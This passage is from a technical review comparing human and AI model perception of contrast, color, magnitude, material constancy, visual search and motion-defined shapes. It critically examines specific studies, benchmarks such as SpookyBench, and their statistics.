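Cai and colleagues avoided prompts by testing the vision encoders of 45 models directly. They gave an encoder two images, such as a faint striped patch and a uniform field, and measured the angle between the two sets of features it produced. They divided the angle by 180 degrees, so 0 means the encoder represents the images identically and 0.05 means the representations are 9 degrees apart. If an encoder had human contrast sensitivity, patterns at the human threshold would produce about the same small angle whatever their frequency.

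They also changed the encoders to accept finer gradations than an ordinary image file contains. In an 8-bit image, one step at mid-gray changes the light by about 0.9% contrast, and people can detect fainter patterns than that under good conditions. A model that receives ordinary files may miss the faintest patterns because of the file format.

None of the encoders reproduced the human contrast sensitivity function. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, had a sensitivity curve with roughly the same arch shape as the human one. OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, responded irregularly across frequencies. All the models lost sensitivity in dim images faster than people do, perhaps because their training photographs were mostly well exposed.

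Agreement was better for contrast masking, in which a visible background pattern makes a similar pattern harder to detect. As the background's contrast increased, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP needed about as much extra contrast as people do to detect the pattern. Cai and colleagues suggest that models learn masking better than detection because natural photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background.

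The last test measured contrast constancy, using patterns that are easy to see. People match the contrast of coarse and fine stripes almost correctly once both are well above the detection threshold, even though they are more sensitive to one than the other. This constancy helps objects look the same from near and far. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly showed it, except for very coarse stripes, but most of the other models did not.

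The researchers tried several ways to measure the distance between features and kept the one that agreed best with human data. Because this choice favors agreement, it makes the remaining mismatches more convincing and the agreements less so. A small angle between features doesn't prove that a model can't detect a pattern, because later layers could amplify the difference. Encoders that aligned well with people were not consistently larger or better at ordinary vision tasks, so better models won't necessarily respond to contrast more as people do.

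Complete multimodal models also differ widely when they judge visible contrast. Mehmood and colleagues had models rank images by contrast and found that Qwen's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.86, Gemini's at 0.79, and Intern's at 0.14. The reported p-values correspond to seven images, so the order of the models could easily change with a larger set.

### Color differences

A computer stores a color as three numbers for red, green and blue. Equal steps in these numbers don't look equal to people, who notice a small change in some colors much more easily than in others. Color scientists therefore developed CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colors look to a person.

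*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* tests which measure of difference best predicts whether a model can tell two colors apart. In more than 68,000 trials, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B picked the odd color out, judged whether two colors were the same, or chose which of two colors matched a third. The CIEDE2000 color-difference formula predicted their answers better than any distance calculated directly from the stored color values. When colors also varied in lightness, the models departed systematically from the formula.

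A model that compared raw pixel values could notice a one-step change in any color, so the human pattern must come from training. In Qwen, the vectors that represent image patches at the start of the network closely followed the stored pixel values (R² of 0.97, against 0.46 for CIEDE2000), and the human pattern emerged only in later layers. The result concerns only how hard color differences are relative to one another, so a model could follow CIEDE2000 perfectly and still need differences five times as large as a person does.

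In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared 50 encoders with human color discrimination. Around each of 18 reference colors, they sampled 250 colors that people can't distinguish from the reference and 250 that people can. They then compared the 250 colors that each encoder placed closest to the reference with the 250 that people can't distinguish from it, dividing the number of colors in both sets by the number in either. The best encoder scored about 0.22, which they interpret as weak alignment.

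That score is hard to interpret, because picking 250 of the 500 colors at random would do better. A random choice would share about 125 colors with the human set, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 colors overlap, so the encoder would have to place many clearly different colors closer to the reference than nearly identical ones. The scoring may have differed from the published description. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence against human-like color vision in models. Even if the study is right about encoders, the pattern could emerge in later layers, as it did in Qwen.

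### Judging magnitudes

Thresholds measure the smallest difference an observer can detect. The exponent in Stevens's power law describes how the apparent size of a clearly visible quantity grows with its true size. People usually have an exponent of about 1 for length but about 0.7 for area, so a square with twice the area of another looks only about 1.6 times as large.

In their October 2026 study of GPT-5.5, Yang and Chen measured exponents for eleven visual properties. In each of 48 trials per property, the model assigned a number to one image and then to another in the same conversation. Its exponents for length, area, angle and line density were all between 0.985 and 1.001. If the human exponent of 0.7 for area applies to these stimuli, GPT-5.5 judges area more accurately than people, although the study included no human participants. Even when the exponent is near 1, individual estimates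 can scatter widely around the right trend.

The exponent for lightness was about 0.88. It isn't comparable with the usual human exponents for brightness because the researchers measured the stimulus on a lightness scale that already corrects for human perception, not in physical units of light.

Three color scales had negative exponents, from −0.75 to −0.53, meaning that GPT-5.5 gave smaller numbers to colors that stood for larger values. A follow-up indicated that this happened because, without a legend, the model read grays on a computer's scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, whereas the chart's scale ran from white to black. It read the other colors by their hue angle. This difference in convention, which a legend might fix, doesn't show that GPT-5.5 misperceives the colors.

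### Does an object keep its appearance?

A white wall still looks white at sunset, and a plate seen from the side still looks round. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 33 models 253 tests of color, size and shape constancy, some of which used videos. People did better than the models on all three, and the models did best on shape and worst on color. However, the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of their seven participants answered correctly, which guarantees a high human score. The models, such as GPT-4V, are also now old.

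Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *AppCon-Bench*, made a much better-controlled comparison. They rendered objects with different materials, shapes and lighting, and asked which of two candidates was made of the same material as a reference. The candidates differed from the reference either in shape or in lighting. There were 420 human participants across the five tasks and 12 open models. The best model overall, Qwen3.8-27B, compared with people as follows:

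| What changed | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Both kinds of trial combined | 80.2% | 77.0% |

The task was a forced choice on identical images, so a tendency to say "yes" can't explain the difference between the two conditions. The same pattern appeared in two variants of the task, one with additional images for context and one with a third candidate. The most likely explanation is that the model depends more than people do on how highlights and texture fall across a particular shape, though the study doesn't test this directly.

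Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also report that context helped both people and models with difficult materials. They based this claim on the 20% of trials that each observer had found hardest without context. Such trials include some that the observer missed by bad luck, so accuracy on them would rise in a second test even if context didn't help. Over all trials, both people and Qwen were slightly less accurate with context than without it.

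When asked whether two objects had the same material, Gemma-4 31B was right 71% of the time and people 63%. Gemma may have scored higher just because it was more willing to answer "different". An old LLaVA model scored 24.5% on the same question and showed no agreement with people beyond chance. If LLaVA always answered "same", its score implies that about a quarter of the pairs matched, so an observer who always answered "different" would have scored about 75%. Hit and false-alarm rates are needed to tell whether Gemma had such a bias or was more sensitive than people. In another task, which allowed several answers, the models chose too many matches.

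### Visual search

In a visual search task, the observer looks for a target among distractors. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, so additional letters barely slow people down. Finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts requires combining color and shape, which is called a conjunction search, and each additional letter takes time. In the human data that Wick used, each additional item in a conjunction search added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. People take longer when the target is absent because they have to check more of the display.

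Models that answer without reasoning can't take longer on harder images, so difficulty shows up in their accuracy. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B, all since superseded, along with 90 people whose viewing time was limited. Observers had to say which quarter of the image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The target was always present, so a bias toward answering "yes" couldn't affect the results.

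GPT-4o found a digit of a unique color 85% of the time, whether there were few distractors or 99. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same color, its accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. Fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 examples improved this search considerably, even with more distractors than the training images contained, so part of the difficulty came from a lack of training on the task. In displays of shaded balls, GPT-4o showed the same bias as people, locating a ball lit from below more often (73%) than one lit from above (55%).

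*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested three lightweight Google models and 1,250 people on 6,300 images containing 4 to 256 objects. Each person saw a small sample of the images. The models and people reported whether a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in 3D scenes, was present. When the target's color was unique, the models made errors on less than 5% of trials at every display size, but in some conjunction searches their error rates reached 40% to 50%. Across 18 conditions, human and model error rates had a correlation of 0.82, so the same kinds of display were difficult for both. This does not show that both failed on the same images.

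The models differed from people in two searches. In one conjunction search with 256 objects, they missed at most 9% of the targets but reported a target in more than half of the displays without one. In the hardest 3D search, they missed up to 79% of targets but had almost no false alarms, so their criterion for reporting a target was much stricter. The rates in the conjunction search still imply a d' of up to about 1.3, so the models could partly distinguish displays with a target from those without one, despite the false alarms. These figures are averages over three models, and individual models may have behaved differently.

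People and models also seem to differ in strategy. In a display of 128 objects, one yellow square might be hidden among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In another, it is hidden among 43 blue squares, 42 yellow circles and 42 blue circles. People found the second kind easier, probably because they ignored everything blue and had only 42 yellow circles to check instead of 64. The models did worse on the second kind. They had to answer in a single pass and couldn't narrow the search and look again.

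In Wick's experiment, the reasoning models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found conjunction targets almost perfectly in displays of 32 letters. The poor accuracy of older and smaller models therefore doesn't reflect a general limit of machine vision, although Wick didn't test displays with as many as 256 objects.

### Can reasoning tokens stand for time?

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and Wick used its length in tokens (words or parts of words) as a substitute for reaction time. In a conjunction search with the target present, each additional letter added about 5 tokens to GPT-5.5's count, but in a search for a unique color it added almost none. Across 16 combinations of task, display size and target presence, the model's average token count correlated with human reaction time at 0.73. However, half of those combinations were easy color searches, so the difference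 between easy and hard tasks could account for much of the correlation.

More letters also mean smaller details to resolve, so Wick blurred the letters without changing the layout. GPT-5.5 used no fewer tokens on sharp displays than on mildly blurred ones, which suggests that the extra tokens came from searching rather than from difficulty reading the letters.

Wick emphasizes that GPT-5.5 reversed the human pattern in the conjunction search, using more tokens per letter when the target was present (5.0) than when it was absent (2.9). But when all the letters were black and the model had to find a T among Ls, it followed the human pattern, using 3.8 tokens per letter with the target present and 12.5 with it absent. The reversal is therefore specific to some displays and can't support a general claim that models don't check for absence.

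Both models counted Ts among Ls correctly on at least 96% of trials. This is weak evidence for the claim that models count accurately where people would lose track, because there were never more than four Ts and no people took the test. People with unlimited time might do just as well.

A model's token count could behave like reaction time, because the model produces tokens one after another and each requires another pass through the network, so more tokens mean more sequential computation. But a model can also search without writing anything. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens to search for a T among Ls, regardless of the number of letters, and was always right. In the main experiment, its token count had a correlation of only 0.21 with human reaction time. Opus adjusts how much it reasons, so a token count that doesn't rise with the number of letters may mean either that the search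 was easy or that the model didn't reason in writing.

When Opus searched for a tilted bar among vertical ones, it reported one in 49 of 100 displays that had none. Its token counts alone would have made the task look easy. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the same displays but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it looked for a vertical bar among tilted ones. Response time in seconds can also mislead. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, GPT and Grok reached the same top accuracy on eye charts, but with opposite patterns of response time.

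Evidence from text tasks is also mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave people and models problems that require finding the best explanation of some facts. After controlling for problem length, which affects reading time, the researchers still found a positive correlation between token counts and human response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which uses 50 invented words, found a positive correlation for o4-mini but no general correspondence across models. Even a strong correlation doesn't establish that people and models use the same algorithm, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out.

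Token counts are therefore a reasonable measure of effort within one model, on one kind of task, provided the experimenter also reports accuracy. They can't be used to compare search speed between models or be converted into milliseconds. Wick also couldn't rule out that a model writes more about a busier picture. Capping the number of tokens at several levels would test this directly. If the model uses the tokens to search, a low cap should reduce accuracy most in crowded conjunction displays and leave searches for a unique color unaffected, much as a brief exposure does with people.

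### Less sensitive, more sensitive or similar?

The table sorts the comparisons by their most likely interpretation.

| | Finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | Faint, coarse patterns (small open models) | A strict criterion may exaggerate the gap |
| | Matching a material across different shapes | No closed frontier models tested |
| | Conjunction search in a single pass | Reasoning models do much better |
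| More sensitive | Very fine patterns (some small open models) | Depends on the assumed viewing distance and on false alarms |
| | Matching a material across different lighting | The advantage is under 3 percentage points |
| | Proportional judgments of area (GPT-5.5) | One model, with human figures from other experiments |
| Similar | Which color differences are hard to see | Absolute thresholds may still differ |
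| | Masking by a background pattern (DINOv2 and OpenCLIP) | Measured in features, not answers |
| | Finding a target of a unique color | Both are near their best possible score |
| | Proportional judgments of length (GPT-5.5) | One model, with human figures from other experiments |

The material-matching result is the best supported of the "less sensitive" entries because people and models answered the same forced-choice questions about the same images. None of the "more sensitive" entries is as strong as the earlier result on AI-generated portraits, where Claude Fable 5 had a much higher d' than young adults.

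Several of the most striking differences don't belong in the table. The lightweight models' extreme answers about whether a target was present mainly reflect a different criterion, and GPT-5.5's reversed color scales reflect a different convention. A better camera or a sharper image wouldn't correct either problem, though asking a different question might correct the first and adding a legend might correct the second.

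## Can models see shapes and actions that only motion reveals?

A motion-defined stimulus is a video whose content can be seen only from how its elements move, not in any single frame. People recognize such content almost perfectly. Most of the motion networks and multimodal models tested on such videos between 2024 and September 2026 did little better than guess. But some of the tests gave the models so few frames that a person would probably have failed too, so the scores make the gap look better established than it is.

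### Hiding a shape in motion

In the random-dot task described earlier, the observer reports only which way the dots move. To hide a shape among the dots, an experimenter moves the dots inside its outline one way and those outside it another way, or at random. The dots have the same size, brightness and spacing everywhere, so the outline is invisible in any single frame. Each dot usually vanishes after a few frames and a new one appears elsewhere, which keeps dots from collecting along the edge of the shape and revealing it.

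*Time Blindness* (2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of videos that hide words and pictures in dense noise. Each frame shows one pattern of random black and white pixels inside the hidden shape and another outside it. From frame to frame, the inner pattern slides up and the outer one slides down, while the outline stays still. Any single frame contains only random pixels.

Two neighboring frames are enough, in principle, to recover the shape. If we shift the second frame back by the distance the inner pattern moved, every pixel inside the shape matches the first frame, while only about half the pixels outside it match, assuming black and white are equally common. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels therefore has 100 matches if it lies inside the shape and about 50 if it lies outside.

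The earlier example of dots that move 60 pixels between sampled frames shows why the frames have to be close together in time. SpookyBench videos average about 47 frames per second, so a model that samples one frame per second has almost nothing to compare.

Rotation can reveal a solid object. Suppose dots cover a cylinder with a radius of 50 pixels that turns 2 degrees per frame. A dot in the middle of the visible side moves 1.7 pixels per frame, but one 43 pixels from the middle moves only 0.9, because it is mostly moving away from the viewer. An observer can infer the curve of the surface from these speeds.

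Point-light displays show a moving figure only as dots at its joints. They remove clothing, background and objects, but they don't rule out single-frame shortcuts as strictly as noise does. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that people can detect an upright figure from its extended limbs in one frame. Surrounding the figure with drifting dots makes this much harder.

### How motion energy works

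Motion energy is a way of measuring movement directly from pixels, without recognizing what is moving. Vision scientists proposed it in 1985 to explain human motion perception. A version that Simoncelli and Heeger published in 1998 works as follows:

1. Stack the frames of a video into a block, with time as its third dimension. An edge that stays still traces a line parallel to the time axis, while a moving edge traces a slanted one. The faster it moves, the greater the slant.
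2. Apply filters to the block, each tilted to match one direction and speed.
3. Square each filter's output, so that a black edge and a white edge count equally.
4. Average the squares over a small neighborhood.
5. Divide each result by the combined output of the filters, so that high contrast doesn't pass for more motion.
6. Combine filters with different orientations. Through a small window, a long edge reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself, so many velocities are possible. Usually only one velocity fits edges of every orientation.

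A simplified example shows why this works on noise. Suppose a row of pixels, each randomly worth +1 or −1, slides one pixel to the right per frame. A filter for that motion adds up one pixel from each of nine frames, stepping one pixel to the right each time. It adds the same value nine times, so its total is +9 or −9 and the square is always 81. A filter for leftward motion adds nine unrelated values, which mostly cancel, and its square averages 9. Any one of those squares could be large by chance, so the averaging in step 4 matters.

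Most modern software for estimating motion uses optical flow networks, which compute learned features for each of two frames and then match them between the frames. The networks learn these features from textured scenes, so the features may not distinguish one patch of random dots from another.

### Forty flow networks and a model from 1998

Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, compared the two approaches. They attached the same kind of small network to each of 40 versions of optical flow networks and to Simoncelli and Heeger's model. They trained only this small network, on 901 realistic synthetic videos, to mark which pixels belonged to a moving object. Then they tested every combination on 100 new videos and on random-dot versions of those videos with exactly the same motion, which none had trained on.

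The score is the overlap between the marked shape and the true one, meaning the area they share divided by the area that either covers:

| Source of motion estimates | Ordinary video | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GMFlow (best flow network on dots) | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| FlowFormer++ (best on ordinary video) | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Of the 40 flow networks, 22 outperformed motion energy on ordinary video, but none came within 0.2 of it on dots. Many of the newer networks, which did best on ordinary video, were among the worst on dots.

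The motion energy model used nine frames at a time and the flow networks used two, so the comparison could have been unfair. Tangemann and colleagues gave many of the flow networks nine-frame windows to address this. The networks' scores on ordinary video mostly improved, but the best score on dots was only 0.22.

The structure of the motion energy model doesn't explain its success either. With the same structure but all filters trained from scratch, overlap fell to 0.03 on dots, though it was still 0.59 on ordinary video. Training on ordinary scenes apparently leads a network to rely on appearance, even when it could have learned to ignore it.

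Twelve people and all the models then took a forced-choice test. Each trial showed a shape made of moving dots for one second, followed by two clear shapes, and the observer picked the one that had been in the video. People outperformed every flow network, but the motion energy model matched the best participants. Tangemann and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of dots that could distinguish the two shapes, and only the motion energy model matched people across the range. So a fairly simple computation is enough for this task, and models that lack it do so because of how they were designed and trained, not because machines are incapable of it.

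*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also reproduces some human mistakes. The model groups moving points into small particles and particles into objects, weighing the probability of each grouping. In the experiment, 150 people watched random-dot videos and judged whether a red dot and a green dot belonged to the same object. Across 27 videos, the model's accuracy closely tracked human accuracy (r² of 0.86), while that of FlowSAM, a segmentation network that uses optical flow, hardly tracked it (0.04). In one video of a slowly sliding object, 84% of people and 88% of the model's runs wrongly assigned the two dots to the same object.

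Flow networks can handle some kinds of camouflage, however. Li and colleagues also made 140 short videos of objects rotating against a background of the same texture. Pixel accuracy was 0.94 for GenMatter, 0.87 for FlowSAM and 0.33 for another network, SegAnyMo. GenMatter took its motion estimates for these videos from RAFT, one of the flow networks that did badly on Tangemann and colleagues' sparse dots. A dense texture evidently gives such a network enough to match.

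### SpookyBench and the zeros

SpookyBench tests whether multimodal models can name what is hidden in videos of noise. Its 451 videos contain 210 words, 156 objects, 57 moving scenes and 28 simple shapes. Six people watched all of them and typed what they saw. They were right about 98% of the time overall and 94% on the moving scenes. Every multimodal model tested scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which have all since been superseded.

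A separate language model that accepted synonyms and paraphrases also found no correct answers, so strict scoring didn't cause the zeros. Telling the models to look for regions of pixels moving in opposite directions didn't help. Some replied that they could see only random pixels. Others invented an answer, and Qwen models tended to report a clock or a coffee cup whatever the video contained.

People's accuracy on these videos depends heavily on frame rate. In a follow-up with three people and 120 videos, described in the supplement to *Time Blindness*, accuracy was above 95% at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59% at 10, and 0% at 1. Some video models receive only one frame per second, and at that rate people do as badly as the models. Some of the noise came in blocks of up to 3 × 3 pixels, and an outline that cuts through blocks could leave faint traces in a still frame. Since accuracy was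 0% at one frame per second, any such traces weren't enough for people to name anything.

Too few frames can't fully explain the models' results, because the four models that the researchers tested at different frame rates stayed at 0% even at 30 frames per second. Resizing could still be a problem. The videos are 960 × 540 pixels, with noise as fine as a single pixel, and software that shrinks them before encoding would average much of that noise into gray.

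Further training didn't help. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 100, 400 or 1,100 noise videos, and both still scored 0% on the test. They also trained two vision networks, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, just to say whether a video contained a hidden shape. Accuracy stayed close to 50%. *Time Blindness* attributes these failures to the networks' architecture, but they are weaker evidence than they look:

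- The two vision networks received video at 256 × 256 pixels. If the software squeezed the whole frame to that size, each new pixel combined about eight old ones.
- Accuracy was near 50% even on the training videos. Networks this large can usually memorize 100 videos, so the training itself may have gone wrong.
- The multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% on the same task. A blind guesser would get 50%, so a score of zero suggests that its answers were unusable, not that it couldn't see the shapes.

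One passage in *Time Blindness* seems to contradict the models' scores of zero. It reports a sharp threshold at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels, with unnamed models detecting almost no words below it and 85.7% above it. By the paper's basic measure, SpookyBench's word videos average −39 decibels, far below that threshold, so they couldn't have produced the 85.7%. By its measure of how consistently the pixels move, they average almost 8 decibels, so the models should have read most of the words instead of none. Either way, the figure must come from other videos, perhaps ones with text that is partly visible in still frames. The sample may also have been tiny, since 85.7% is six correct out of seven. The 2.5-decibel figure shouldn't be treated as a threshold for motion-defined text.

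### Six options and a moving background

Naming a hidden object is a demanding test, because an observer who sees a vague moving blob scores the same as one who sees nothing. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a forced choice among six options. Its 600 three-second videos, published in September 2026, hide text in drifting dots, objects in rotating dots, and human actions in point-light figures, each against a background of other moving dots. Thirty people did 60 trials each and were right 99.6% of the time.

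The models came out in 2025 and early 2026 and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main test, ten models worked as agents in a web browser, looking at screenshots and clicking on an answer. The best, GPT-5.4, averaged 16.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With a different system for controlling the computer, GPT-5.4 reached 20.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then removed only the background dots. GPT-5.4's average as a browser agent rose from 16.8% to 61.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68.0%. The agents could therefore operate the page and understand the question. But the control doesn't test motion perception, because a word made of dots is legible in a single frame once the background is gone.

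Seeing only screenshots could by itself explain the agents' failure on the full test. The screenshots capture isolated moments of a looping video and don't show how the dots move between them. A person who saw only those screenshots would probably fail too, because people scored 0% on SpookyBench at one frame per second.

Seven of the ten agents scored exactly 13.5% (27 out of 200) on hidden text, and four of those seven also scored exactly 13.5% on rotating objects. The simplest explanation is that they chose the same option whenever they saw only noise, and that this option was correct 27 times. If so, those answers don't measure sensitivity.

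A fairer supplementary test removed the browser and gave the same ten models 10 frames per second of video, or about 30 per clip. The table shows the range across models. People scored at least 98.8% on every kind of stimulus, with or without the background.

| | Browser agents, full test | 10 frames per second, full test | 10 frames per second, no background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 13.5–17.0% | 12.0–21.5% | 94.5–100% |
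| Rotating objects | 13.5–17.0% | 13.0–24.5% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Point-light actions | 14.5–20.5% | 16.7–23.0% | 21.5–33.2% |

With more frames, the models improved only slightly on the full test. Their averages ranged from 17.0% to 20.9%, all a little above chance. The best average corresponds to a d' of about 0.2, compared with more than 4 for people. The models answered the same questions and may have shared a preference for certain options, so even this small advantage over chance may not reflect any perception of motion.

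Sampling therefore explains the browser result but probably not the whole gap. On SpookyBench, people could still name 59% of the hidden content at 10 frames per second, without answer options. They would very likely score well above 21% on Zhang and colleagues' videos at that rate, though nobody has tested this. The videos run at 30 frames per second, so keeping only 10 per second triples the distance each dot jumps between frames. A direct comparison would give the models all 90 frames, check that no software drops or shrinks them, and have people watch the 10-frame version.

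### Actions in a few dots

Unlike with the other two stimuli, removing the background hardly helped models recognize point-light actions. Even without it, the best model identified only 33% of the actions at 10 frames per second, while people identified all of them. Camouflage can't be the main obstacle here. The models did better than guessing, so they extracted some information from the dots, but not enough to tell most actions apart.

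An earlier study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made 158 displays of one person and 70 of two people interacting. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose the right label or intention from three options. The models scored between 26% and 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. Human accuracy was about 93%, but that figure comes from only two people.

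The models also received only eight consecutive frames of 128 × 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, that is about a quarter of a second, less than a single walking step, which may be too short to tell a march from a walk, or sitting down from bending over. The 2026 test avoided this problem by using three-second clips, so its 33% is the more convincing result.

Some models may recognize a static arrangement of dots rather than a movement. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* gives an example where Gemini 2.0 identified a point-light figure as a constellation, while later Gemini models recognized a body. Tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Presenting each display both as a video and as a shuffled set of the same frames would show how much recognition depends on their order.

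### Camouflage, the order of events and illusions

In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar tested the same ability in natural scenes. They asked people and networks to judge the position and size of camouflaged animals that were either still or moving. People and several video networks did better when the animals moved, but networks built for single images didn't. This is the clearest evidence that some current networks gain from motion as people do.

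The task required only locating an animal, not naming it. *Breaking cover* explains that motion helps an observer detect a camouflaged animal but doesn't necessarily help the observer identify it. SpookyBench requires identification, so a model could fail it and still detect that something is moving.

Other studies test whether models use the order of frames when each frame is clear. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) showed models 212 three-second clips, such as snow falling from a roof, both forward and in reverse. People identified the direction 89.2% of the time. The open models scored about 50%, which is chance, and the best result from any model was about 29 percentage points below people. One open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered "forward" every time. Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples helped little.

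People lean toward "forward" too. These clips came from a larger set of 360, in which people called 91% of forward clips forward, but also 39% of reversed ones. That gives a d' of 1.6 and a criterion of −0.5, so they needed less evidence to say "forward" than to say "backward". Matta and colleagues then kept only clips on which people largely agreed and dropped repetitive movements, such as swinging, that look natural in both directions. This removed ambiguous questions but also raised human accuracy from about 78% to 89%, so the gap between people and models would be smaller on unselected clips. The models also saw only two or four frames per second, though that is often enough to tell whether snow is going up or down.

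Models find it much harder to notice a change in the order of frames than a change within a frame. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, either replaced a frame with noise or swapped two neighboring frames. In their main test, models consistently detected the noise but were generally near chance on the swaps. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as a reversed action. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL's size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its score on spatial anomalies from 19.3% to 56.2%, but its score on temporal ones stayed at about 3%.

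Some motion information may still reach the language model, since *Which Way Did It Move?* reports that all nine video models it covers show the readout failure described earlier.

Some still images make people see motion that isn't there. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten motion networks on the Rotating Snakes illusion, a picture of patterned rings that appear to turn. They imitated eye movements by shifting the picture 15 to 120 pixels. Nearly all the networks detected real rotation correctly, but only one, which combines motion energy with a second pathway for more complex patterns, partly reproduced the illusory rotation. It did so for gray and for blue-yellow rings, but for red-green rings it often detected rotation in the wrong direction.

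A network that reports no motion in a still picture is correct, so this difference from people isn't a weakness in itself. It matters as a test of whether a network computes motion as people do, and it could matter to someone who wants to predict what a human viewer will report.

### Why a score of zero gives no threshold

If an observer fails on every stimulus, the psychometric function never reaches the level that defines the threshold. The experimenter can't tell whether the threshold is beyond the range of the test or doesn't exist. On SpookyBench, a model that can almost read the words scores 0%, and so does one that processes each frame separately and could never read them.

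Zero correct answers out of 451 already implies, with 95% confidence, that a model's true success rate on such videos is below about 0.7%, so more videos of the same kind wouldn't help. The experimenter needs easier stimuli. One way to make them is to vary the number of useful dots, as Tangemann and colleagues did. Another is to start with Zhang and colleagues' hidden text without a background, which models read almost perfectly, and add background dots a few at a time.

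Making a stimulus easier can let in the single-frame shortcuts that the design was meant to exclude, so each level needs a frozen version as well as a moving one. The following numbers are invented. A word made of dots is slightly brighter than its background, the observer has six options, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Extra brightness of the word | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
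|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, frozen | 100 | 92 | 50 | 17 |
| Person, moving | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Model A, frozen | 98 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Model A, moving | 98 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Model B, frozen | 98 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Model B, moving | 98 | 90 | 58 | 20 |

In the last column, where only motion reveals the word, the two models score almost the same, and both would appear blind to motion on a benchmark built from such videos. In the other columns, Model A does no better when the dots move, but Model B's threshold, the extra brightness it needs to score 58% (halfway between guessing and perfect), falls from about 15% to 10%, so it uses motion a little. If a later version of Model B improved, this threshold would fall further well before its score in the last column approached the human one.

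## Where in a video model does motion information get lost?

A model can score at chance on a motion task for three reasons. The software may never have sampled the frames that show the motion. The encoder may have received those frames but produced vectors that don't distinguish one motion from another. Or the vectors may contain the motion information, but the language model doesn't turn it into the right answer.

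Three measurements separate these causes. The experimenter shows people exactly the frames that the model receives, looks for the motion in the encoder's output with a simple classifier called a linear probe, and asks the model. With invented numbers for a four-option question about direction, the results might be:

| Cause | People shown the same frames | Probe on the encoder | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
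| Never sampled | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Never encoded | 98% | 26% | 26% |
| Encoded but not reported | 98% | 97% | 26% |

### Frames the model never receives

Sampling too few frames can lose a motion or make it look like a different one. Suppose a wheel with one white spoke makes three-quarters of a clockwise turn per second, and the software samples one frame per second. In each new frame, the spoke appears a quarter-turn counterclockwise from its last position, so even a person shown only those frames would probably report a slow counterclockwise turn. *EchoPrune* (2026), a paper on making video models more efficient, explains such errors with the Nyquist limit, which requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. The wheel therefore needs more than 1.5 frames per second.

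*Moment-Video* (2026) tested models on events that last only a moment, using different frame rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at 1 frame per second to 38.3% at 5, but was no higher at 16 (36.6%). Qwen3.5-27B gained less than 2 points over the whole range.

Two annotators also examined the frames that open models received for 300 of the questions at 8 frames per second. They judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, yet the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly. The annotators may have been too generous, because they knew the correct answers and this makes evidence easier to find. But frame sampling could explain most of the errors only if the annotators were wrong about most of the questions.

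*Motion-as-Prompt* (2026) describes a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. Software analyzes the original video and marks the paths of moving objects on the sampled frames. This can improve the model's answers, but a model that reads a path drawn on a still picture hasn't necessarily perceived any motion.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

To make a linear probe, a researcher runs labeled videos through a model without changing it and records the vector x that it produces at one stage. The probe gives each possible answer k a score:

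score_k = w_k · x + b_k

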